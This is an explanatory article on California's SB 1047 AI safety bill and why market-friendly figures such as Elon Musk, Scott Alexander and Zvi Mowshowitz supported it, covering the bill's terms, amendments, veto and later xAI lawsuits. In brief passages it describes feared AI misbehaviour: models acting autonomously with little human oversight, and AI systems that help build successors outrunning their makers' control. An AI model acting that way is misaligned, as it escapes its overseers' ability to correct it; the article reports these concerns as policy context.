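# Libertarian-leaning and tech-industry supporters of California's SB 1047

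## What did SB 1047 require, and why was free-market support for it unexpected?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill about the most expensive AI models. Its author, San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener, wanted companies that build such models to plan and test for catastrophes before releasing them. The worry was that a model might, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or knock out a power grid. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

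Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did most organisations that argue for free markets. More surprisingly, Elon Musk endorsed it, and the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz defended it, as did a few startup founders who call themselves libertarians. Whether these supporters were being inconsistent depends a good deal on what the bill would have done.

### Which models, and which harms

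Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. The bill used the number of operations and their cost to decide whom to regulate. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a cost above $100 million, priced at average cloud rates when training began. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the duties of a developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

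From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the law's operation thresholds but not its dollar thresholds, which would only have risen with inflation. The two main thresholds were 10^26 operations and $100 million, so once computing cost less than one dollar per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations would have fallen outside the law. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Guide to SB 1047*, was very confident that prices would fall that far by 2027. He concluded that the agency could in practice narrow the law's reach but not extend it to models below the dollar threshold. The legislature would have had to pass another law to do that.

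The bill was concerned with "critical harm", of which it recognised four kinds:

1. The creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties.
2. Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it.
3. Harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.
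4. Other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The fourth item is open-ended, and a critic could fairly worry about what a future attorney general might include in it. But the bill excluded harms that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms to which the model did not materially contribute.

SB 1047 did not cover everyday complaints about AI. Scott Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, an overview for the Carnegie Endowment, that California congresswoman Zoe Lofgren objected to this because she wanted the state to deal with demonstrable problems, such as deepfakes and discrimination, instead of hypothetical ones. Wiener answered that other bills dealt with many of those demonstrable problems.

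### What a developer had to do

Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, including by skilled and well-funded attackers, and be able to shut it down. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out the precautions it would take, the tests it would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it had complied. It then had to follow the protocol, review it every year and publish it. It could redact trade secrets, legally confidential material and anything that would endanger the public, but the state attorney general could ask for the full version.

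The company wrote the plan. The state did not prescribe particular tests or design choices, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, a supporter, thought this made the bill a light touch, according to Kohler.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records good enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

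SB 1047 also required an independent auditor to check the company's compliance every year from 2026, and the company to publish a redacted report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The company had 72 hours to tell the attorney general if someone stole the model's weights, or the model acted without being asked, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Mowshowitz, who went through the bill clause by clause, called the audit the first requirement that one might reasonably consider an extra cost, though he presumed that anyone spending $100 million on training could afford it.

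The final text limited the shutdown duty to training runs and to copies under the developer's own control. The duty caused a lot of confusion because developers can't recall an open model's weights once people have downloaded them. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that people would stop building on open models if the law meant that someone could switch those models off. Mowshowitz called the limit a special exemption for open models, since everyone else had to be able to shut down everything. In his reading, though, the original developer stayed responsible for what other people did with cheap fine-tunes of its model, and a company might well hesitate to publish weights for that reason. Li could therefore be partly right that the bill would discourage open models, though not because of the shutdown duty.

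Under the bill, a developer also could not stop its staff or contractors from taking safety concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, or punish them for doing so. These protections applied even to concerns about models too small to fall under the bill's other rules.

When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, SB 1047 required the operator of a very large computing cluster to identify the customer and their means of payment, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. Banks follow similar "know your customer" rules. Libertarians would probably find these requirements the most objectionable part of the bill.

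The attorney general was responsible for enforcement and could sue for damages, an injunction (a court order to stop or fix something), and in some cases a civil penalty. The penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how the protocol compared with those of rival developers, and how seriously the developer had investigated the risks.

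### The amendments of August 2024

Much of this dated from mid-August, when Wiener noticeably softened the bill as it went through the Assembly Appropriations Committee. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, goes through the changes one by one. Calvin was policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, an AI company that the law would have covered.

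Throughout the bill, the legal standard for developers changed from "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe to "reasonable care". Reasonable care is the ordinary negligence standard, which requires the precautions a sensible person would take, given their burden and the risk. Californians were already subject to a similar standard. In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that existing law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

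The amended bill dropped two features that had alarmed the industry. Companies would no longer have to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and Calvin stressed that the bill now created no new criminal liability. The bill also no longer created the Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have overseen developers. The division's most important tasks moved to the Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, and companies would publish the documents they would have sent to the division.

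The amendment that matters most for the argument about libertarianism allowed civil penalties against developers only where a violation had caused actual harm or created an imminent risk. Before any harm occurred, enforcement was mostly limited to injunctions, which California courts grant only against a threat of irreparable injury. Mowshowitz considered this a big compromise and found it rather scary to hold back serious fines until after a large harm, given how large the harms might be.

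The $10 million floor for fine-tuning also dates from August, as does the removal of a clause that would have made developers and cloud providers charge according to a uniform price schedule. That clause had no obvious connection to catastrophes. Mowshowitz called price controls bad and the clause's removal a strict improvement.

The amendments loosened the bill overall, but they tightened the rules for auditors, replacing optional guidance with binding regulations and adding penalties for misrepresentation. Kohler reports that some advocates of regulation thought the amended bill was watered down. Anthropic moved to measured support, while Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed opposed.

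### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and for months it met little resistance in the legislature. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) records a Senate vote of 32 to 1 on 21 May and Assembly committee votes of 8 to 0 in June and 9 to 1 in July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the June hearing, opened with a statement in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI systems.

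The final votes were closer. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to the official *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Other reported counts include 49 to 15 and the 41 to 7 in Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024), which was presumably taken before every member had voted. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments on 29 August, by 29 to 9 according to Bloomberg Law and 30 to 9 according to other accounts.

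Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, mainly because he thought it regulated the wrong thing. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it picked out models by size and cost, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He also made a brief free-market argument, boasting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worrying about curtailing innovation. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. On the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he announced that his administration had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state. Libertarians could take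 only limited comfort from the veto, because rules that follow the use of AI and also reach small models could easily cover far more businesses than SB 1047 did.

### The libertarian presumption against prior rules

Libertarians usually want the law to respond to injuries after they happen. In their view, people should be free to build and sell things without asking permission, and if they hurt someone, a court can make them pay. Libertarians object to rules imposed beforehand because officials have to guess which dangers will turn out to be real, and with a new technology they will often guess wrong. They also argue that such rules can keep products from being built, and that this loss is hard to see. And because big companies can afford compliance staff while their smaller competitors can't, a rule meant to restrain an industry may end up protecting its leaders. SB 1047 looked like this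 kind of rule, since it required companies that hadn't harmed anyone to carry out plans, tests and audits because of disasters that had never happened.

The free-market opponents who said much of this included Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government; Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University; and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Kohler records a related objection from industry groups, that the bill regulated how companies develop models when it should have regulated harmful uses. The objection is serious, and the August amendments only partly met it. They delayed most penalties until after harm had occurred, but companies' duties still began before training.

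Mowshowitz said the debate was strange partly because it involved so many hardcore libertarians, some of whom supported the bill, and partly because most participants had never examined legal language so closely. He thought many objections to the bill were really objections to routine features of American law, such as the duty to take reasonable care not to hurt others.

The market-friendly supporters whose reasons follow are Musk, Alexander, Mowshowitz and the libertarian founders. A market-friendly supporter here is someone with a documented preference for markets over regulation who either backed the bill or judged it reasonable. The looser label "libertarian-leaning" fits the founders best, since they call themselves libertarian. It fits Mowshowitz fairly well because he objects on principle to price controls and most regulation. It is harder to apply to Alexander, who once wrote a long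 critique of libertarianism but later grew more sympathetic to it. Musk complains loudly about regulators, but he had called for AI regulation for years before the bill existed.

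## Why did Elon Musk endorse the bill?

Musk announced his support on X on Monday 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly's final vote. "This is a tough call and will make some people upset", he wrote, but "all things considered" he thought California "should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". He explained that he had been "an advocate for AI regulation" for over 20 years, and likened this to regulating "any product/technology" that might endanger people. Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* and The Hill's *Elon Musk comes out in support of California AI legislation* give the same wording.

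Musk's endorsement was lukewarm. He didn't mention any of the bill's provisions, explain what made the call tough, or say whether the August amendments had swayed him. We have to infer his reasons from what he said and did before and afterwards.

Scott Wiener had little reason to expect Musk's support. The two had clashed often, and in July 2024 Musk announced that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters from California to Texas in protest at a state law that stops school districts from requiring teachers to tell parents about a child's gender identity. His companies had also argued for years with the federal agencies that oversee cars and rockets. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that this endorsement excited him most. Opponents had cast the bill as the work of nanny-state Democrats, a description that did not fit Musk.

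### What Musk told the governors in 2017

Musk gave a much fuller account of his thinking on 15 July 2017, at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. AP reported at the time that he first asked some governors to lift the franchise laws that stop Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. Libertarians would welcome that request, since those laws protect car dealers from competition. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, then asked whether robots would take everybody's jobs, and Musk turned to what he saw as a bigger worry.

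e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, a transcript of this part of the session, records his argument. He told the governors that regulation normally comes after bad things happen and the public protests, when the government, after many years, sets up an agency over the objections of companies that don't like taking orders. He thought this was bad but survivable with cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because the failures hurt some people without hurting society as a whole. But he called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and therefore "a rare case" in which government should act before the harm, because by the time it reacted it would be too late.

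Musk also argued that AI companies have to race because any company that doesn't build AI while its rival does will be crushed. Shareholders will ask a chief executive who slows down why the competitor is faster. Only a regulator can tell all the teams at once to pause and make sure that what they are building is safe. Economists call this a collective-action problem because every company might prefer a slower pace, but none can risk slowing down alone. Someone who likes markets can accept this argument because it points to a specific failure of competition.

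Musk told the governors that being regulated was no fun and that he was "against over regulation for sure". But he thought even extremely libertarian people would want somebody to check that aircraft makers don't cut corners in a bad quarter. Many libertarians would reply that insurers, courts and an airline's fear of losing its customers can do that job, and Musk gave no reason to think they can't.

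Musk's 2017 proposal also went further than SB 1047. He described regulators who would have to be convinced that AI was safe before companies could proceed, which amounts to licensing. SB 1047 let developers make that judgement first, subject to action by the attorney general and the courts, so anyone who held Musk's earlier view would have found the 2024 bill rather mild. He did soften his proposal by telling the meeting that government should begin by gaining "insight" into the state of research, according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) reports that he repeated the point that August and added that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI.

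Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican governor who had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, immediately raised the free-market objection. He told Musk he was surprised to hear him propose rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with" (KPBS, 2017). Rose Law Group Reporter's *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement* records part of Musk's reply, which was that the companies working on AI would squawk, "most of them, not mine". Musk also doubted that they would leave over reasonable rules, and pointed to Boeing, according to Rindels's *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*. Neither remark really answers Ducey's objection, which was about making rules before understanding AI. Musk had already given a better reply, that if the first bad accident could be the last, nobody can wait to find out exactly what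 they are dealing with. That reply works only for people who think such an accident is reasonably likely.

In 2017 Musk described AI as a rare exception to a general dislike of rules, but his 2024 post compared it with "any product/technology" that might endanger the public. The 2017 argument should appeal more to a libertarian, because it accepts the presumption against regulating in advance and then explains why AI falls outside it. The 2024 argument is weaker because it gives someone who objects to product regulation in general no reason to make an exception for AI. Musk had used both arguments in 2017, when he also brought up the aviation regulator, and a two-sentence post has little room for philosophy.

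His claim of "over 20 years" is also hard to confirm. KQED traced his warnings to 2014, when he compared AI developers to people who summon demons they think they can control, and to a 2015 letter he signed about an AI arms race. By the time of the post, he had been warning publicly about AI for about ten years, which is still longer than almost anyone else in the industry.

### Fear, advice, rivalry and spite

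The simplest explanation is that Musk meant what he wrote. He had been giving the same warning for a decade, and the endorsement did not obviously serve his own interests. *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) pointed out that the law would probably affect Musk too. His AI company, xAI, founded the year before, had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. The endorsement also put him at odds with Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned loudly against the bill and had invested in xAI three months earlier.

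Some critics doubted Musk's fear of AI even in 2017. KQED quoted Maureen Dowd of Vanity Fair as saying they thought he was mostly polishing his brand and that his warnings were part of a sales strategy. The charge is hard to refute, because saying that his industry is building something godlike promotes it whether he means to or not. But he could have promoted AI with warnings alone, without supporting a law that would let the attorney general sue him.

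Advice from Dan Hendrycks may also have played a part. Hendrycks, an AI researcher, was xAI's safety adviser and had founded the Center for AI Safety, which Alexander names as one of the bill's three co-sponsors. Alexander imagined that Hendrycks deserved a lot of the credit for getting Musk to weigh in on this bill. This is an informed guess, since much of Alexander's account comes from anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, but he presents it only as his own supposition. It plausibly explains why Musk spoke up about one state bill out of the dozens on AI that year, and why he did it in time for the vote. It can't explain why Musk favoured regulation, because he had already made the case for it to the governors in 2017.

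Some opponents also suspected Hendrycks of a conflict of interest. He held equity in an AI company, and they argued that he stood to gain from the law he was lobbying for. Alexander reports that Hendrycks gave away the equity, worth about $20 million, which suggests that money was not his motive.

The cynical explanation is that Musk endorsed the bill out of rivalry with OpenAI. He co-founded the company in 2015 and recruited its first chief scientist, then fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman. By August 2024, Hetzner notes, he had sued OpenAI twice. OpenAI announced its opposition to SB 1047 days before Musk endorsed it. The dispute between them went to trial in April 2026, where, according to AI Law Wiki's *AI & Law News for April 30, 2026* (2026), Musk testified that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit mission for which he had donated $38 million.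 He sought $134 billion in damages. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had quit when he didn't get his way. xAI had also accused OpenAI of taking its trade secrets, in a separate suit that a federal judge dismissed, as Law360 reported in *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

Musk had a motive to annoy OpenAI, but SB 1047 was a poor way to do it. The bill put the same duties on xAI, a younger company with fewer people and less practice at carrying them out. One critic, the AI entrepreneur Bindu Reddy, thought the bill would materially hurt xAI because, in her view, its Grok models had caught up only by drawing on open-source work. She asked why Musk would support it at all. Musk was also still on OpenAI's board when he asked the governors to regulate AI in 2017, so his opinion can't have come from the rivalry, though the rivalry may have made the difficult decision to endorse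 the bill a little more appealing.

Moving out of California would not have freed xAI from rules that bound its rivals, because SB 1047's duties depended on how much computing power went into a model and what it cost, not on where the company had its head office. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had joked that Musk's plan was to move out of California and then support legislation that would hurt the state. Musk had announced only six weeks earlier that he was moving SpaceX and X to Texas, but xAI was still in California.

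Of the four explanations, Musk's long-held fear of AI accounts for the most, and Hendrycks's influence is consistent with it. The other two hold only if Musk chose a method that would damage his own company.

### Was he a hypocrite?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute criticised Musk more sharply, marvelling at his chutzpah in calling himself a long-time advocate of AI safety after what Thierer described as a decade of evading the federal road-safety agency's rules on self-driving cars. Thierer also accused Musk of moral hypocrisy for calling AI a threat to humanity's existence while hiring AI engineers as fast as he could.

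Musk's 2017 speech offers an answer to Thierer's complaint about cars. Musk told the governors that car accidents hurt particular people, while AI might end civilisation. Someone can consistently oppose rules for the first risk and support rules for the second, and many libertarians who worry about AI hold roughly this view. But that answer doesn't fit Musk's 2024 justification for the bill, which compared AI with any other product that may endanger the public. Cars are such a product, and the software that drives them is AI, so Thierer's complaint holds by Musk's own standard.

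Musk could defend the hiring with his argument about the race. If one company stops building AI, very little changes as long as its competitors continue, and asking for a rule that would bind everyone, oneself included, isn't hypocritical. People who think taxes should be higher don't usually send the government extra money. But Musk did more than stay in the race. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months, and that same year he founded a new laboratory to compete with them, which someone who believes competition is the danger should at least hesitate to do.

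A more recent allegation, if true, is also unflattering. In 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming it had fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about the safety and bias of its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. SB 1047 would have protected staff who took safety concerns to the state, and an employer who believed in that part of the bill would presumably want to hear such concerns before the state did.

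### Did xAI support the bill?

In a list of the big AI companies' positions, Alexander wrote that xAI supported SB 1047, but the news reports don't confirm this. Fox Business, The Hill and Hetzner cite only Musk's post. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared AI companies' political positions in *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). The only item it lists for xAI on SB 1047 is that the company's chief executive backed the bill on X. Its entry for Anthropic, by contrast, describes the company raising concerns and helping to shape the final text.

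In September 2024, after the bill had passed, about 120 current and former employees of AI companies published a statement arguing that companies could feasibly test whether their most powerful models might cause severe harm, and that it was appropriate to expect this of them. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) names Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, among the signatories. His signature is the nearest thing to a company position from xAI. A head of legal doesn't usually sign such a statement against the owner's wishes, so it suggests that nobody at the top of xAI objected to the bill, although the signatories were acting as individuals. Alexander's description is best read as shorthand for Musk, who controls the company.

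xAI doesn't seem to have formally endorsed SB 1047. An endorsement would have slightly strengthened opponents' argument that the bill was an attempt by big AI companies to shut out smaller competitors. Alexander responded to that argument by pointing out that three of the biggest companies had opposed the bill.

### Musk and xAI after the veto

If Musk endorsed SB 1047 out of a settled belief that California should regulate the most powerful models, he should have found it easy to support SB 53, Wiener's narrower 2025 bill on transparency. His company, xAI, did not back it. KQED reported that September that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support SB 53, and two months later the Future of Life Institute still found no public stance from xAI. It also found none on New York's RAISE Act, another state measure on the safety of advanced AI, or on whether Congress should override state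 AI laws. xAI's silence does not amount to opposition. OpenAI, by comparison, wrote to Newsom to argue against adding state requirements to federal and international ones.

In the first months of 2025, Musk ran the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's campaign to cut federal spending, staff and regulation. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047. Hetzner had warned in his report on Musk's endorsement that a new president could easily do this. Musk may not have been involved in the revocation, but he supported an administration that was removing rules on AI.

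The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary document that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. In July 2025 xAI agreed to sign its chapter on safety and security but refused to sign the chapters on transparency and copyright. The company complained that other parts of the Act and the code were bad for innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. This is probably the best evidence that xAI distinguishes between rules against catastrophe and other rules, because it considered both kinds at the same time and accepted only the rules against catastrophe.

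xAI draws a similar line in its lawsuits, though less neatly. In the same month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they use to train their models. xAI sued to block the law at the end of December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in a complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes its property by making it reveal trade secrets. California's lawyers answer that the summaries are ordinary factual disclosures about a product, which the courts allow more readily, and that xAI hasn't identified any trade secret it would have to publish.

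In March 2026, a federal judge in Los Angeles refused to suspend California's AI data disclosure law during xAI's lawsuit. He found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the argument on 18 November. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reported that the court had published no decision ten days later.

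AB 2013 has little to do with catastrophes, so in principle Musk could fight it and still want SB 1047. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry about a ruling broad enough to nullify existing transparency laws and prevent new ones. SB 1047 would have made developers publish their safety and security protocols, which they could also have challenged as compelled speech. The state would have had a stronger case for this requirement, because preventing mass casualties is a more important purpose than helping customers compare products, and because SB 1047 let companies redact their trade secrets. Still, the precedent Musk's company is seeking might have invalidated part of the bill he endorsed.

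In April 2026 xAI also sued Colorado over a law that requires safeguards against discrimination when automated tools help make decisions about employment and certain other matters. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes xAI's claim that the law makes developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". Trump's Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. A market-friendly supporter of SB 1047 would not object to this suit, because Colorado's law covers everyday decisions, which SB 1047 did not regulate, and opposing officials' control over what a chatbot may say is a strongly libertarian position.

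On 12 September 2026, Musk again backed caution about AI, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models. According to Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026), Amodei feared that AI systems that help build their successors could outrun their makers' ability to control them. Altman agreed publicly, and Musk followed. His entire comment, according to Brewster's *'Dario is right'* (2026), was "Dario is right". Musk was siding with Altman a few months after the two had faced each other in court, which makes it harder still to explain his views on AI safety as only a grudge.

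The call was close to what he had told the governors nine years before, but in 2017 he wanted a regulator to slow everyone down, and in 2026 the companies' leaders were agreeing among themselves to do it. Within ten days, an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of an illegal agreement that might harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit, whatever its merits, illustrates why Musk wanted the government involved in 2017. Competitors who agree to slow down together risk looking like a cartel, which they avoid if a law slows them all down.

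Musk has mostly acted on the principle that government should act early against AI catastrophes and otherwise leave AI companies alone. This principle fits his speech to the governors and his positions on SB 1047, the European safety chapter and the slowdown. It also allows for his company's lawsuits against two state AI laws, which a general principle that AI should be regulated would not. SB 53 is the main exception, because it addressed catastrophic risk and Musk's company said nothing in its favour.

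Self-interest explains the lawsuits and the silence just as well, but it doesn't easily explain his endorsement of SB 1047. Musk's support for restraining AI in these years came to two sentences in 2024 and three words in 2026, while xAI has taken its opposition to state rules through a federal trial court to the court of appeals. He is probably sincere about the danger, but it is much less certain that he would accept a law like SB 1047 once it started to cost xAI money.

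## What persuaded Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz that the bill was reasonable?

Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote thousands of words about SB 1047, mostly on what particular clauses meant. This makes their reasons much easier to check than Musk's two-sentence explanation of why he backed the bill.

Alexander, a psychiatrist, is one of the best-known members of the rationalist community, which is concerned with clear reasoning and, often, with the dangers of AI. He is not quite a libertarian, but he is quick to suspect regulators when something costs too much. In a 2016 post about the soaring price of the EpiPen, an emergency allergy injector, he blamed the FDA for keeping competitors off the market and contrasted this with chairs, which anyone may make and sell. He also liked Scott Wiener's efforts to let Californians build more homes.

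Mowshowitz has stronger free-market credentials than Alexander. He founded Balsa Research, a small policy organisation that campaigns to repeal the Jones Act. This 1920 law requires ships that carry goods between American ports to be built in America and owned and crewed mostly by Americans. It protects shipyards from competition at shippers' expense. When Mowshowitz first went through SB 1047, in February 2024, he thought it would help on balance. But he called its proposed public computing cluster a terrible idea and said he was generally against California trying to act like the federal government.

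### How Alexander changed his mind

Alexander (2024), in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, expected to dislike SB 1047. He joked about his distrust of the state senate, and people on Twitter had been saying that the bill would ban open-source AI, or even all AI. After reading what Mowshowitz had written about it on his blog and in the magazine Asterisk, and looking at the bill himself, he decided that it had sounded bad mainly because people were misrepresenting it.

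Opponents' exaggerations were a good reason to drop an objection, but they didn't show that the bill was good. Alexander supported it because he thought AIs stronger than GPT-4 might do damage, as bad medicines and defective aircraft do, and that a weak, carefully aimed law was a sensible compromise between safety and innovation. He also thought complying would cost very little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already ran tests much like those in the bill, and he guessed that testing would add less than 1 percent to the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on training.

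If most of the big companies were already running the tests the bill required, it would mainly have kept them from stopping and made Meta, the exception he named, start. Someone who distrusts regulation could reasonably ask whether that was worth a new law.

Alexander wasn't a neutral judge either. He distrusted Sacramento, but he had worried about AI for years, which gave him a reason to hope the bill would be good. After the veto, he revealed that an ex-girlfriend had once explained AI risk to a state senator, which he counted as part of the story behind the bill.

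### Three claims about the bill

People arguing about SB 1047 were often discussing different versions of it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions between 20 March and 22 August. Alexander and Mowshowitz published their main defences in May. The clauses they discussed appear in the 16 April version and were still in the bill in early June, when the legislature amended several of them, so we can compare their claims with the wording of the time.

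The most prominent criticism was that the bill banned open models. Dean Ball wrote that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". The bill's shutdown requirement seemed to do this, because nobody can shut down a model that other people have already downloaded.

In the version of SB 1047 printed in April, a "full shutdown" covered all copies of a model on computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Mowshowitz argued in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation* that "a person" had to mean the developer. If the drafters had wanted to cover every copy in the world, they would have had no reason to mention custody or possession, since every computer is in somebody's possession. Courts usually assume that the words in a statute are there for a reason, and I think most judges would have agreed with him.

 

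The drafters wrote "a person" where they could have written "the developer". Alexander admitted in a footnote that this was a little ambiguous. He mistakenly took "person" to mean a corporation, though the bill's definition began with "an individual". He also relied on the magazine Asterisk, which had asked Senator Wiener's office and heard that he meant the narrower reading. A court might not have given that answer much weight.

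In June the California Legislature replaced "a person" in the clause with the original developer and the operators of computing clusters. It also exempted models that people obtain under a standard licence without negotiating, as with open models. The critics had probably misread the clause, but its wording did need fixing.

The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm was a bigger threat to open models, because it also took modified versions into account, and anyone who has an open model's weights can train its safeguards away. Alexander accepted that companies would therefore have to stop publishing their best models once those models could help people build nuclear weapons, and he thought this sounded good. Mowshowitz replied to Ball that no existing open model was large enough for the bill to cover. This didn't fully answer Ball's claim, which was about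 new models, but it was still a wild exaggeration for Ball to say "all".

The bill required developers to certify certain things to the proposed Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group, wrongly warned that the division could jail people "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Mowshowitz replied that perjury in California requires a person to know the statement is false, and that the state had brought only a handful of prosecutions in 2022. Alexander added that he certifies medical leave forms under penalty of perjury all the time and doesn't go to jail if his diagnosis is wrong.

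The bill also protected developers who made some honest mistakes. A developer that could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability in its model could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the duties. If it claimed the exemption in good faith before training and turned out to be wrong, it was still in compliance as long as it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements.

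That clause wouldn't have helped a developer that discovered its mistake a year later. The developer would have risked a criminal case for perjury only if it had lied. But if it had overlooked a foreseeable risk, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of what the model cost to develop, not counting labour.

The claim that the bill would burden startups is harder to judge. Alexander wrote that only companies training giant models had to worry about the bill, and that was true in May 2024. Mowshowitz estimated that 10^26 operations would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars and that no released model, including GPT-4, had used that many.

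But the bill did not yet set a minimum training cost for the models it covered. It also covered any model that developers could expect to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024, even if it used less computing power. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost about $1 million 17 years later, which many startups could afford. Better training methods would let them match the 2024 standard even sooner.

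Mowshowitz replied that small developers would be safe for years, and that later ones could get an exemption if their models were no more capable than already exempt models. If a small company built something on the level of GPT-5 from scratch, he thought it could owe the public some reports. This view is reasonable, but it implies that the bill could eventually have reached startups. The June amendments addressed this by dropping the performance test and adding the $100 million floor.

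Alexander also overstated how free small developers would be to adapt a big company's open model when he wrote that they could do whatever they wanted with it. The bill would have given them no duties of their own, but if the model had no exemption, its original developer would have had to set "reasonable requirements" for them to prevent catastrophic misuse.

### The objections Alexander accepted

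Alexander divided the objections into dumb ones and good ones, and listed more good ones. He was puzzled that the bill barred developers from even training a model if an unreasonable risk remained, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. He wondered whether this just meant the state could get angry at a company whenever something went wrong, and he wanted the legislature to clarify it.

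He also found the rule on cyberattacks vague. For example, someone might ask GPT-4 for a well-written phishing email, use it to trick an employee out of a password, and use the password to blow up a power plant. Alexander wished the bill were clearer about whether the model would have caused such an attack, though he sympathised with lawyers who complain that programmers expect laws to be as exact as code.

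Another problem was that somebody could, in theory, spend tens of millions of dollars training another company's open model until it became dangerous. The original company might then have to trust a judge to see that it wasn't at fault. Alexander thought this unlikely, because anyone with that much computing power would probably build their own model, but he wanted the law to exclude it.

He also conceded that 10^26 operations might be a trivial number in thirty years, and that the bill would then burden academics and small startups for no good reason. He hoped that legislators would update it, as they had updated California's minimum wage, which started at 15 cents an hour. A libertarian would expect them to forget, and the Jones Act, which is still in force after a century, suggests that they might.

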